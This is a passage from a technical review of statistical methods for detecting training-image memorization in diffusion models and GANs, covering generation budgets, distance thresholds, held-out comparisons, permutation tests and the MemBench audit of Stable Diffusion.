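Majhi and Bagchi tested such a rule on 61 images from MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Half of the images had 21 or more generations. MemBench counts an image as memorized if any of its generations has an SSCD similarity to it above 0.5. Nine images passed this rule but failed a test based on their median similarity, and typically only about 7% of their generations were above 0.5. An image with that rate would pass MemBench's rule 7% of the time with one generation,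 58% with 12 and 78% with 21.

Majhi and Bagchi also generated one picture for each of 2,365 training images that the model had not memorized, and one of these pictures exceeded 0.5. One false match gives only a rough estimate of the chance of another. If that chance is one in 2,365 per generation for every image, an unmemorized image would pass 0.9% of the time with 21 generations and about a third of the time with 1,000. It would be misleading to compare memorized images that had 21 chances to pass with unmemorized images that had one.

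One remedy is to use a statistic that doesn't tend to change with the number of generations, such as the median similarity between an image and its generations. But the median can't detect copying that happens in fewer than half of them. Another remedy is to keep using the best match but produce the same number of generations for every image. When Majhi and Bagchi produced 12 generations for each memorized and unmemorized image, the best match identified about 46 of the 61 memorized images, and the median about 35.

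When scoring a whole model, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum similarity as well as the 95th percentile, because the percentile can hide rare copies. But what the maximum represents depends on the number of generated images. With 100 images it is roughly the 99th percentile, and with 10,000 it is roughly the 99.99th. Two maxima are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of images. Chen and colleagues list this number among the variables that affect results.

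### Comparing diffusion models with adversarial networks

Nasr and colleagues compared different kinds of generator by generating the same number of images, about a million, with each model. They used two diffusion models and five generative adversarial networks that the models' developers had trained on all of CIFAR-10. They then counted the distinct training images they found, excluding duplicated training images. The table also gives each model's FID, a standard quality score that is lower when generated images are statistically more similar to real ones.

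| Model | Kind | Training images found | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | adversarial | 150 | 2.9 |
| E2GAN | adversarial | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | adversarial | 70 | 12.6 |
| DiffBigGAN | adversarial | 57 | 4.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | adversarial | 49 | 13.0 |

Both diffusion models yielded more memorized images than any adversarial network. OpenAI-DDPM yielded 301, twice as many as the 150 from StyleGAN-ADA, which had the same FID. Chance in sampling cannot explain that gap, because a count of distinct images typically varies by no more than its square root, about 17 for 301 and 12 for 150. This calculation does not cover how much retraining the models would change the counts.

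Nasr and colleagues also conclude that better generators tend to memorize more. The evidence for this is weaker, especially among the adversarial networks, where DiffBigGAN has the second-best FID of the five but the second-lowest count of memorized images. FID also may not be a fair way to match diffusion models with adversarial networks. In Stein and colleagues' experiments, people mistook CIFAR-10 images from diffusion models for real ones more often than they did images from adversarial networks, so a diffusion model may be a better generator than an adversarial network with the same FID.

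Even when two models are compared at the same number of generations, their ranking may change at a different number. Suppose one model reproduces each of 300 training images once per 100,000 generations on average, and another reproduces each of 40,000 images once per 200 million. After a million generations, the first model has reproduced 300 images and the second about 200. After ten million, the first still has 300, while the second has about 1,950. To check for this, one can plot the number of images found against the number of generations and see whether the curves are levelling off.

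The 1,280 images that Nasr and colleagues extracted in their main CIFAR-10 experiment do not belong in this table, although the total number of generated images was the same. They came from 16 models, each trained on half of the dataset, and an image counted if any of the 16 reproduced it.

Each training image was in the training sets of about eight of these models, which together produced about 524,000 pictures. That gave them about half as many chances to copy the image as a single full-data model generating a million pictures, yet the pooled models copied at least four times as many training images. The small training sets, of only 25,000 images each, are a likelier main reason than pooling, because different models tended to copy the same images. Hasegawa and Yasuda describe the memorized images as almost independent of the model. The researchers also found 361 memorized images from a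 StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10, compared with 150 from the full-data StyleGAN-ADA, though the two models may differ in other ways.

Different kinds of generator also memorize many of the same images. Of the 361 images that this StyleGAN memorized, 244 were also among the diffusion models' 1,280. If each kind had memorized images at random, Nasr and colleagues would have expected about 10 in common. Some images are evidently easier for both kinds of model to memorize.

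The difference between half-data and full-data models also helps to explain why Gu and colleagues found no copies in 10,000 pictures from a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. The half-data models produced near-copies of 1,280 distinct images in about a million pictures, a rate of at least 0.12%. At that rate, 10,000 pictures would contain about 12 near-copies on average, and the chance of finding none would be about five in a million, so the smaller number of pictures cannot explain the result by itself. The two full-data diffusion models produced near-copies of only 232 and 301 images, which implies a rate of at least 0.02% to 0.03%. This is consistent with the upper limit of 0.03% implied by Gu and colleagues' result.

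### When a share depends on the budget

The share of near-copies has a stable expected value because researchers compare each generated image with the same training images, however many images they generate. A share that depends on comparing generated images with one another can change with the number generated. One example is the share of spurious images, which recur in a model's output but match no training image. To check whether the number generated matters, Pham repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with eight times as many generated images as training images, instead of the usual four times.

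The overall pattern stayed the same. As the training set grew, memorized pictures became rarer, new pictures became more common, and spurious pictures peaked in between. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the same result. But with 5,862 training images, near the peak, the spurious share rose from 4% to about 6%.

A larger budget would be expected to increase the share of pictures counted as spurious. Suppose a model produces a certain picture once per 50,000 generations. With 5,862 training images, Pham's usual budget is 23,448 generated pictures, and a picture of this kind has a 37% chance of having a match among the others. Doubling the budget raises that chance to 61%. Some pictures that seemed new at the smaller budget therefore count as spurious at the larger one, although the model is the same, so the share of spurious pictures is meaningful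 only when the budget is given.

### Why larger training sets produce more matches

The number of training images affects the estimate even if the model copies nothing. Within a distance $r$ of a generated picture, there are roughly

$$n\,c\,r^d$$

training images, where $n$ is the size of the training set and $c$ reflects how tightly pictures of this kind cluster. The exponent $d$ is the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary. It is usually much smaller than the number of pixel values, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. The nearest training image lies at about the distance where this expression reaches 1, so its distance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$.

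If $d$ is 10, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 images divides the typical distance to the nearest training image by $100^{1/10}$, or about 1.6. A generated picture whose nearest training image was 0.16 away would typically have one about 0.10 away in the larger set. If the threshold for a copy is fixed at 0.1, the picture would go from clearly new to a borderline copy.

The number of matches changes much more than the distances do. At a fixed threshold, the expected number of training images close enough to match a generated image grows in proportion to $n$, the number of training images. If one generated image in 10,000 matched by coincidence when there were 1,000 training images, about one in 100 would match when there were 100,000. Actual copying usually falls as the training set grows, so coincidental matches at a fixed threshold can hide that fall or even make it look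 like a rise.

One solution is to tighten the threshold as the training set grows. Majhi and Bagchi count a picture as a copy if its distance to a training image is at most a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. This keeps coincidental matches rare but excludes more imperfect copies. With $d=10$, going from 100 to 2,000 training images would lower a threshold of 0.035 to 0.026, and a copy 0.03 from its original would no longer count. Some of the apparent fall in copying could then come from the stricter threshold. Pham instead chose the thresholds for CIFAR-10 by inspecting the results for each training set size. For the main models, they ranged from 0.015 to 0.035 in LPIPS distance.

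A relative threshold largely avoids the problem because, as the training set grows, the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images shrink by the same factor. If training images are spread evenly around a generated picture, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere inside the sphere that reaches to the second-nearest. The chance that the nearest is less than $\kappa$ times as far away as the second-nearest is the ratio of two volumes, $\kappa^d$, which does not depend on $n$.

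The disagreement over "one third" greatly changes the number of false matches this formula predicts. With $d=10$, a cut-off of $1/3$ on plain distances produces one coincidental match in 59,049 pictures, while $1/\sqrt3$ produces one in 243. Among 10,000 generated pictures, the average number of false matches is 0.2 with the first cut-off and 41 with the second. Real images are not spread evenly, so these numbers are only a guide.

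### Using equal numbers of training and held-out images

Held-out images offer a more direct correction. If they have no duplicates in the training set, any match with them must be a coincidence. But the comparison must use as many held-out images as training images. Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026) ran into this problem in *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, with diffusion models that generate tables of brain measurements instead of images. They divided each generated record's distance to the nearest training record by its distance to the nearest held-out record. A ratio below 1 means that the training record is closer, which may indicate memorization.

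The training set contained 80% of the data, and the other 20% was held out. If a model has memorized nothing, the real record closest to a generated one is equally likely to be any record in the data, so it will be a training record 80% of the time. Most ratios would therefore be below 1 even without copying.

To correct for this, Whitbread and colleagues grouped the records by characteristics such as age and sex, then randomly drew the same number of training and held-out records from each group. With these balanced sets, the share of ratios below 1 was 49.8% for one model and 50.0% for the other, almost exactly the 50% expected without memorization.

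This result rules out a general tendency to stay close to the training data, but it is weak evidence against rare copying. If 1% of a model's output were exact copies and the rest were equally likely to be closer to either set, the share closer to the training set would rise only to 50.5%. Balancing the sets weakens the test further because it discards about three quarters of the training records. Copies of those records would have no originals left to match, so the share would rise only to about 50.1%.

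For rare copies, it is better to count near-copies within a threshold and subtract the number expected by chance. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) gives a formula for data whose true distribution is known:

$$\lambda=\frac{P_{\text{sampler}}-P_{\text{fair}}}{1-P_{\text{fair}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{sampler}}$ is the chance that the model outputs a training example, and $P_{\text{fair}}$ is the chance that a perfect sampler from the true distribution would do so. The result is 0 if the model outputs training examples as often as the perfect sampler would, and 1 if it outputs only training examples. The formula attributes any excess over $P_{\text{fair}}$ to copying, even if the excess arises because the model favours common kinds of example.

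Nobody knows $P_{\text{fair}}$ for photographs, but a held-out set as large as the training set provides an estimate. Suppose 1.2% of a model's pictures are within the threshold of at least one of 100,000 training images, and 1.0% are within it of at least one of 100,000 held-out images. The formula then puts the copying rate at about 0.2%. With only 10,000 held-out images, the share of chance matches would be about 0.1%, and the formula would give a copying rate of 1.1%, more than five times too high.

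## Comparing with images the model never saw

Subtracting the chance matches gives a better estimate of copying, but it doesn't show whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. Shares of 1.2% and 1.0% mean 1,200 matches against 1,000 if the model generated 100,000 pictures, but only 6 against 5 if it generated 500, a difference that could easily be chance. Similarly, a threshold sets how close a near-copy must be, but not how often a model that had memorized nothing would come that close, and without that rate we can't tell how many of the matches are false alarms.

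Statisticians compare the observed score with a null, which is the distribution of scores a model would get if it had memorized nothing. The p-value is the probability, under the null, of a score at least as extreme as the observed one. If a model has memorized nothing, a researcher who reports memorization only when the p-value is 5% or less will be wrong at most 5% of the time. The null is hard to find because nobody has a version of the model that trained on the same images and memorized none of them. Scores on held-out images can be used instead, since a model cannot have memorized images it never saw.

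### The data-copying test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a test from three sets of images: the training set, $n$ held-out images and $m$ generated ones. It has three steps:

1. Measure the distance from each held-out image and each generated image to its nearest training image.
2. Pair every generated image with every held-out image, and let $U$ be the number of pairs in which the generated image is farther from the training set.
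3. Calculate how far $U$ is from half the number of pairs, in units of its usual chance variation:

$$Z_U=\frac{U-\frac{mn}{2}}{\sqrt{\frac{mn(m+n+1)}{12}}}$$

If the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, each member of a pair is equally likely to be closer to the training set, and $Z_U$ should be near 0. A score far below 0 means the generated images are suspiciously close to the training set, and a score far above 0 means they are too far from it, for instance because they are distorted. When the distributions match and each group has more than 20 images, $Z_U$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a score below −1.64 should occur about 5% of the time.

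Suppose three generated images are at distances 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11 from the training set, and three held-out images are at 0.08, 0.10 and 0.14. If each generated image is paired with each held-out image, the generated image is farther away in two of the nine pairs. If the same proportion held with 50 images in each group, $Z_U$ would be −4.8, and with 200 in each group it would be −9.6. The score therefore measures the strength of the evidence for copying rather than the amount of copying. Pu and colleagues, who use the same $Z_U$ for 3D shapes, compare models only at equal sample sizes and similar quality, because poor shapes that are far from every training shape also raise the score.

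A model may copy in one part of the data and produce poor images in another, and the two effects can cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the training images into clusters, calculate $Z_U$ within each, and average the results into a score called $C_T$, giving more weight to clusters with more held-out images. Each cluster needs at least 20 images, which limits the number of clusters. Their ImageNet test had only 50 held-out images per category, enough for three clusters.

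One test of $C_T$ used a simple generator that picks a training point at random and adds noise to it. With almost no noise, its outputs are near-copies of training points. $C_T$ fell sharply as the noise shrank, while FID and two other common quality measures hardly changed, because they give better scores to models whose outputs resemble the training set.

### Copying around a single image

Even with clusters, the 2020 test can miss obvious copying. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows this with 2,000 training points arranged in two crescents. The paper's artificial model sometimes reproduced one of 20 training points almost exactly, and otherwise scattered points too widely. Without clusters, the test detected no copying even when 40% of the output was copies, because the scattered points offset the copies. With 20 clusters, it detected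 copying when 30% of the output was copies, but not when 20% was.

Their alternative looks at each training image separately. Let $p(B)$ be the chance that a new real image falls in a region $B$, and $q(B)$ the chance that a generated image does. A generated image $x'$ is a $(\lambda,\gamma)$-copy of a training image $x$ if some ball $B$ centred on $x$ contains $x'$ and satisfies

$$q(B)\ge\lambda\,p(B)\quad\text{and}\quad p(B)\le\gamma$$

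Generated images in a ball around $x$ count as copies if the model produces images there at least $\lambda$ times as often as they occur in the real distribution, and if the fraction of real images in the ball is at most $\gamma$. In the crescent experiment, $\lambda$ was 20 and $\gamma$ was 0.00025. If one real image in 10,000 falls in the ball and one generated image in 400 does, the ratio is 25 and the generated images in the ball are copies. If only one generated image in 1,000 falls there, the ratio is 10 and they are not. A perfect model has $q=p$ everywhere, so it copies nothing by this definition, however close its images come to training images.

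The copy rate is the share of generated images that copy any training image. To estimate it, the researchers find the largest ball around each training image that meets both conditions, then generate a fresh batch and count how many of its images fall inside any of the balls. They can estimate $q(B)$ by generating more images, but $p(B)$ is harder to estimate because a tiny ball usually contains no real image except the one at its centre. They therefore count the real images in a larger ball and scale the result down, assuming that probability shrinks as a fixed power of the radius. In the crescent experiment, this method detected copying at a copy rate of 10%, the lowest they tried, and gave no false alarm for a perfect model.

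Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved a guarantee. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, a large enough training set ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$c_{-}-\varepsilon\le\hat c\le c_{+}+\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat c$ is the estimated copy rate, while $c_-$ and $c_+$ are the true rates under slightly stricter and slightly looser values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. The number of training images needed is at most of the order of

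$$\frac{d\,\ln\!\big(d/(\delta\varepsilon p_\varepsilon)\big)}{\varepsilon^2 p_\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of values per image and $p_\varepsilon$ describes how large a ball can be before the scaling assumption fails. Nobody knows $p_\varepsilon$ for photographs, so the guarantee promises that the estimate will eventually be right without saying how many images that takes. The researchers also proved that no method can avoid needing more data as $p_\varepsilon$ shrinks.

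The definition misses a model that copies its training images and then applies a colour filter, because the results are far from the originals in pixel distance. It could also count a model as copying a training image of a blue sky because the model generates plain blue skies 20 times as often as they really occur, even if the model had stored nothing about that image.

### Typical pictures are close to everything

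Majhi and Bagchi raise a similar objection to the 2020 test. Many generators favour typical images and produce too few unusual ones. Typical images are relatively close to most real images, whether or not the model trained on them, so the output of such a generator can be closer to the training set than held-out images are, even without copying.

They showed this with points in ten dimensions instead of images. The real points followed a standard normal distribution, with 200 for training and 200 held out. Three artificial models drew points from normal distributions of different widths and never used the training points. A fourth model copied 20% of its output from the training points. On average, a held-out point was 2.14 from its nearest training point. The last column gives the p-value from Majhi and Bagchi's own test.

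| Model | Average distance to nearest training point | $Z_U$ | p-value, their test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too concentrated, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Same width as the data, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Too spread out, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Same width as the data, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The 2020 test indicates copying much more strongly for the concentrated model, which never saw the training set, than for the model that did copy. The calculation is correct, and the generated points are closer to the training set than held-out points are, but this does not prove that the model copied.

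Stein and colleagues had found signs of the same problem in real image generators in 2023. They calculated $C_T$ with test images the models had never seen in place of the training set. A memorization score should then have stopped indicating memorization, but $C_T$ hardly changed. They suspected that $C_T$ mainly reflected how narrow a range of images each model produced.

This casts doubt on one of Meehan and colleagues' results. They tested BigGAN, an adversarial network with a setting that trades variety for quality, and found that $C_T$ stayed well below 0 until variety was almost at its maximum. They took this to mean the network produced too many images near its training images. But reducing variety makes a model's output more typical, which would lower $C_T$ even without copying.

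### Shuffling the labels

Majhi and Bagchi's test asks whether generated images are closer to the training images than to the same number of held-out ones. It works with any score that rises when the generated images resemble the training images more than the held-out images. After calculating this score, one mixes the two sets of real images, randomly relabels half of them as "training" and the rest as "held-out", and calculates the score again. After $B$ such shuffles, the p-value is

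$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels}}{1+B}$$

The concentrated model passes this test because its output is about as close to the held-out points as to the training points, so the true labels score no higher than shuffled ones.

The test is exact if the developer chose the training images at random from a larger pool and the held-out images are a random sample of the rest. If the model's output does not depend on which images it trained on, then, given that output, every way of dividing the real images into two equal sets is equally likely to be the true one. The true score and the $B$ shuffled scores are therefore $B+1$ scores drawn in the same way, and the true score has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. This holds for any score and any number of images, and it does not assume that scores are normally distributed. With 199 shuffles,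 the lowest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

The argument fails unless the images were split at random into training and held-out sets. If the held-out images come from a different website or a later year, generated images may resemble the training images more simply because the two share a general style. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in lawsuits over training data. Showing that an accusation is unlikely to be a false alarm requires knowing how the model would behave if it had not trained on the disputed data. Outsiders can't find this out because they don't know exactly what was in the training set and can't retrain a large model.

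### Results for 29 small generators

Majhi and Bagchi compared several scores on 29 small image generators trained on CIFAR-10. Sixteen were diffusion models, and the other 13 were adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. Variational autoencoders learn to compress images into short codes, then decode random codes into new images. Each of the 29 models generated 500 images. Four models copied heavily, with near-copies making up at least a fifth of their output. Another 24 copied essentially nothing, with at most six near-copies each. They set aside the remaining model as a borderline case.

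Every score detected the four heavy copiers. The table shows how many of the other 24 each score flagged at the 5% level. For the random split, the held-out images came from CIFAR-10's training set, but the model had not trained on them. Three models had trained on the whole training set, so the researchers used CIFAR-10's test images for those three in both columns.

| Score | Null | Flagged, random split | Flagged, test images |
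|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_U$ | normal curve | 10 | 12 |
| $Z_U$ | shuffled labels | 5 | 5 |
| $C_T$ | shuffled labels | 4 | 6 |
| Share of generated images whose nearest real image is a training image | shuffled labels | 7 | 7 |
| Near-copies of training images minus near-copies of held-out images | shuffled labels | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling halved the number of cases that $Z_U$ flagged with the random split, from 10 to 5. Most of the remaining cases are probably not statistical accidents, since 24 tests at the 5% level should produce only about one false alarm. The shuffling test checks whether a model's output depends on which images it trained on, and an overfitted model's output does, even if the model never reproduces a training image. In the clearest example, an adversarial network trained on only 50 images, about 84% of the output was closer to a training image than to any held-out image, but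 none of it was a near-copy.

Overfitting like this shifts many images slightly toward the training set, which changes any score based on averages or on which image is nearest. These shifts don't affect the count of near-copies, because an image is counted only if its distance to a training image is less than a quarter of the typical spacing between neighbouring real images.

The count's perfect record partly reflects how Majhi and Bagchi grouped the models. They used the same distance to decide which models copied, so a model in the group of 24 had almost no near-copies for the count to find. A separate experiment gives better evidence. They took 500 images from a model that copied nothing and replaced some of them with slightly noisy copies of training images. With 10 copies, the count detected copying in all five trials at each of two noise levels, and with 5 copies it did so in most trials.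 $Z_U$ and the nearest-image share needed 50 copies for reliable detection. Looking only at very small distances therefore avoids alarms about overfitting and makes rare copying easier to detect.

The count still depends on the distance cut-off. With a stricter cut-off it missed one of the four heavy copiers, and with a looser one it flagged two models that copied nothing. Majhi and Bagchi prefer a score that combines the number of copied training images across all distances below the cut-off. This score detected the missed copier at every cut-off they tried, but flagged one of the 24 models with the random split. For the borderline model, which produced 24 near-copies in 500 images, the score's p-value was 0.055 with test images and 0.02 with the random split.

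### MemBench and its controls

The shuffling test shows whether a model copies, but not which images it copies. For individual images, Majhi and Bagchi used *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024), a collection of prompts that trigger copying in Stable Diffusion. Hong, Oh and Sung found many of these prompts without access to the training set. A memorized caption was already known to change the model's first noise estimate unusually strongly, so their program started from a blank sentence and replaced one word at a time, favouring words that increased this change. They then generated 100 images for each promising prompt, looked for groups of at least 20 similar ones, searched the web for matching originals and checked the matches by hand. By also varying known prompts, they collected 3,000 prompts for 151 images in the first version of Stable Diffusion.

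Majhi and Bagchi could still retrieve 61 of the originals. For comparison they used control images, which were training images of a similar kind that the model had not memorized. They generated 12 images from each of 300 control captions and measured the median SSCD similarity between each control image and its own 12 generations. They did the same for each MemBench image. If $N$ is the number of controls, the p-value of a MemBench image is

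$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls with at least as high a median}}{N+1}$$

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value, and Cooper and colleagues use the same kind for text. The p-value here is valid if a MemBench image that the model had not memorized would behave like another control.

Testing 61 images separately at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms if the model had memorized none of them. Majhi and Bagchi instead control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false entries in the list of images they report. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\times k/61$, and reports all images up to that rank.

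This procedure certified 36 of the 61 images. At rank 36 the limit is 0.0295, so at most seven of the 300 controls could score as high as a certified image. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved that the procedure's guarantee holds even when all the tests share one set of controls. But the guarantee is an average over possible sets of controls, so an unlucky set can produce more false entries. Majhi and Bagchi checked for false alarms by repeatedly treating 61 controls as MemBench images. The procedure certified at least one of them in 0.01% of 20,000 trials.

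### Two controls that give wrong answers

Two simpler ways to build the null would have given misleading results. One is to test whether the pictures generated from a caption resemble its training image more than they resemble random images. They usually do, because the caption describes that image. A picture generated from "red leather sofa" will look more like the original sofa than like a random photograph, even if the model memorized neither. When Majhi and Bagchi applied this test to 2,365 control images, it classified 596, about one in four, as memorized. Their audit avoids this error by measuring how similar each image is to the pictures generated from its caption, then comparing the result with the same measurement for control images.

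The other method is to generate one image for each of many control captions, pool the similarities, and draw from the pool at random to simulate the generations of a single caption. Some captions consistently produce closer matches than others, and pooling averages this difference away. For groups of about 21 generations, the simulated medians had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 for real captions. Because the null distribution was about three times too narrow, ordinary variation looked like memorization. The number of reported MemBench images rose from 36 to 47. Some of the extra 11 may be memorized, but this method does not justify a claim about its error rate.

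Using more control captions also helps. With 61 controls, the audit certified 32 images, and no p-value could be lower than 1/62. Generating more images from the same 61 captions would not lower that limit.

### How many generations the audit needs

The audit needs few generations per image. With one generation it certified about 31 of the 61 images on average, and with two it certified about 37, as many as with 12. Two are enough here because the model reproduces the certified images, at least roughly, in most attempts. Using 100 control captions instead of 300 made almost no difference.

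An audit based on the highest similarity also catches occasional copying, so it certified about 46 images with 12 generations per image. These included all the images that the median had certified but the benchmark's fixed rule had missed.

### The fixed rule of 0.5

MemBench's fixed rule, which needs only one generation with a similarity above 0.5, flagged 39 of the 61 images, and the median audit certified 36. Thirty images passed both, nine passed only the rule, and six passed only the audit. The rule misses images whose generations are consistently similar to the original but never exceed 0.5. A similarity of about 0.18 was enough for the median audit because so few controls reached it.

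The audit with the highest similarity certified about seven of the nine images that passed only the rule, so the rule was mostly right about them. The rule's main weakness is its unknown error rate.

Majhi and Bagchi then repeated the audit with methods meant to prevent copying. They also generated new images for the controls under each method, so that any general change in image similarity would affect both groups. In the table, "caption encoding adjusted" means a program alters the caption's numerical form until it has less influence on the first noise estimate. "Attention rescaled" means the network gives less weight to the words that trigger copying.

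| Method | Certified by median | Images with any generation above 0.5 | Share of generations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 25% |
| Four random words added | 11 | 22 | 9% |
| Four random numbers added | 10 | 22 | 10% |
| Caption encoding adjusted | 0 | 21 | 4% |
| Caption encoding adjusted more strongly | 0 | 9 | 1% |
| Attention rescaled | 6 | 17 | 6% |

Majhi and Bagchi emphasize that most of the methods only roughly halve the number of images flagged by the rule, while the audit stops detecting between two thirds and all of the certified images. Much of this contrast arises because a single match is enough for an image to count. The share of generations above 0.5 fell by at least 60% under every method. Hong and colleagues report this kind of share, which fell from 45% to 9% when they added four random words.

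The median shows whether a user would typically get a copy, while the fixed rule shows whether a copy came back at least once. After the milder adjustment of the caption encoding, a user would no longer typically get a copy, so the median audit certifies nothing. But 21 images still came back at least once, and a persistent user could probably obtain copies of them. Majhi and Bagchi recommend the audit based on the highest similarity for such cases, but they report no results from it for these methods.

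An image can lose certification by just missing the cut-off, which doesn't prove that copying decreased, so Majhi and Bagchi compared the similarities directly. The median similarity fell for all 36 images under every method, while the controls hardly changed. With random words added, the typical MemBench image had a median similarity of 0.056, close to the controls' average of 0.052. Without controls, a reader could not tell that 0.056 leaves almost no copying to remove. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), for example, compares methods by raw similarity to training images and treats lower values as less memorization.

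Hong and colleagues used a different baseline: images found by searching the web with MemBench prompts, which had an average similarity of 0.088 to the memorized ones. They conclude that existing methods for reducing similarity are still not good enough, because these methods also made the generated images match their prompts less well.

### Limits of the audit

The single-image results come from one benchmark and three closely related models: Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022), its successor 1.5, and a version of 1.5 that a user had trained further. The median audit certified 36, 35 and 30 images respectively. The number of generations needed could be quite different for a newer model that copies less often.

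The choice of candidate images matters too. Majhi and Bagchi also tested Stable Diffusion 2, which often copies the layout of a product photograph but changes the product. When they compared each prompt's generations only with the image matched to its caption, the audit certified none of 164 images. Yet 75% of the generations had a similarity above 0.5 to some image on the list. When they compared the generations with the whole list, the audit selected 189 of 197 prompts. But most of the listed images showed flooring, while the control captions covered many subjects, so a flooring caption might score higher than the controls even without copying.

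Stable Diffusion also has no random held-out set for the shuffling test. Majhi and Bagchi instead used training images that the model had not memorized. However, $Z_U$ gave a positive result even for pictures generated from control captions, which suggests that the two sets of real images were not fully comparable.

Both kinds of test require access to training images, and the single-image audit can only find copies of images on its list. If a developer keeps the training set secret, outsiders can't run the shuffling test. Even the developer can run it exactly only if the held-out images are a random sample from the same pool as the training images.

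## How memorization gives way to generalization

In Majhi and Bagchi's experiments, diffusion models trained on 100 or 200 images mostly reproduced those images, while models trained on thousands produced no detectable near-copies. The training objective rewards copying whether the training set is small or large, which explains why models copy but makes it harder to explain why copying stops as the training set grows.

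### The best possible denoiser

Estimating the noise in a noisy image $x_t$ is equivalent to estimating the clean image. To minimize the squared error, the network should output the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, giving more weight to the more probable ones. A training set contains only $n$ candidates, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, so the best estimate is

$$\hat x(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x_j\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)}$$

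Adding noise also scales each image down to $\sqrt{a_t}\,x_i$. The weight $w_i$ is large if the distance between the noisy image and this scaled-down version is small relative to the amount of noise. An image that occurs ten times in the training set appears ten times in the sum, so it counts ten times as much as it would if it occurred once.

Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel images with values 0.2 and 0.8, and the noisy pixel is 0.4 after rescaling. The table shows the best estimate at different noise levels, where $s=\sqrt{(1-a_t)/a_t}$ is the standard deviation of the noise after rescaling.

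| Noise $s$ | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 0.8 | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 34% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 18% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.20 |

With a lot of noise, the best estimate is a blend of the two images. As the noise vanishes, the nearer image gets all the weight. Generation ends with almost no noise, so a model that used this denoiser would output only 0.2 or 0.8.

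With real images, a single training image dominates the ideal denoiser's output at much higher noise levels, because the differences between images add up over thousands of pixel values. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.25 in each of their 3,072 pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Their squared differences sum to 192. If one of them receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, a viewer would see little but static, but the ideal denoiser would typically still give that image about $e^{96}$ times as much weight as the other.

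Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) that the denoiser with the lowest possible training error always recreates training images unless the training set grows exponentially with the number of values per image. No real dataset is nearly that large, so a diffusion model that produces new images has not reached the lowest possible training error.

Majhi and Bagchi suggest that this makes diffusion models different from adversarial networks, which are trained only to match a distribution. None of their 13 adversarial networks and autoencoders produced a near-copy in 500 generations each. But the only real images an adversarial network's discriminator receives are the training images, so a perfect discriminator would reject everything else. All five adversarial networks in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* did reproduce some training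 images, with about a million generations each.

### Limited capacity

One explanation for why models produce new images is that the network is too small to represent the ideal denoiser. To measure this limit, Gu and colleagues looked for the largest training set for which at least 90% of a model's outputs are copies. They trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 for 40,000 passes through the data, ten times as many as usual.

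The limit was about 1,000 images for a network of standard width and about 5,000 for one 2.5 times as wide. Adding layers raised the limit much less. With six times as many blocks of layers at each resolution, it was only between 1,000 and 2,000 images, lower than with a moderate number of blocks.

The standard network could memorize more images when they were smaller, with a limit of slightly more than 4,000 at 16 by 16 pixels and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. The first result is consistent with a fixed storage capacity, because 4,000 images of that size contain about 3.1 million values, the same as 1,000 full-size images. The second fits less well, because 8,000 of the smallest images contain only half as many values.

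A simple shortage of parameters cannot explain these limits. The widest network had about 219 million parameters, while the 5,000 images it could memorize contain about 15 million values. Even all of CIFAR-10 contains only 154 million values.

Another experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that the limit depends partly on how hard the task is to learn. They assigned labels to the training images at random and trained on all 50,000 images. More than 65% of the generated images were copies, compared with none when there were no labels. A likely reason is that, given a label, the ideal denoiser averages only over the images with that label, so it has fewer images to tell apart.

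### Training that ends before memorization

Developers usually stop training long before a network reaches its lowest possible error. To measure the effect of stopping early, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces from CelebA. At many points during training, they generated 10,000 images, measured their quality with FID and counted copies with the one-third rule.

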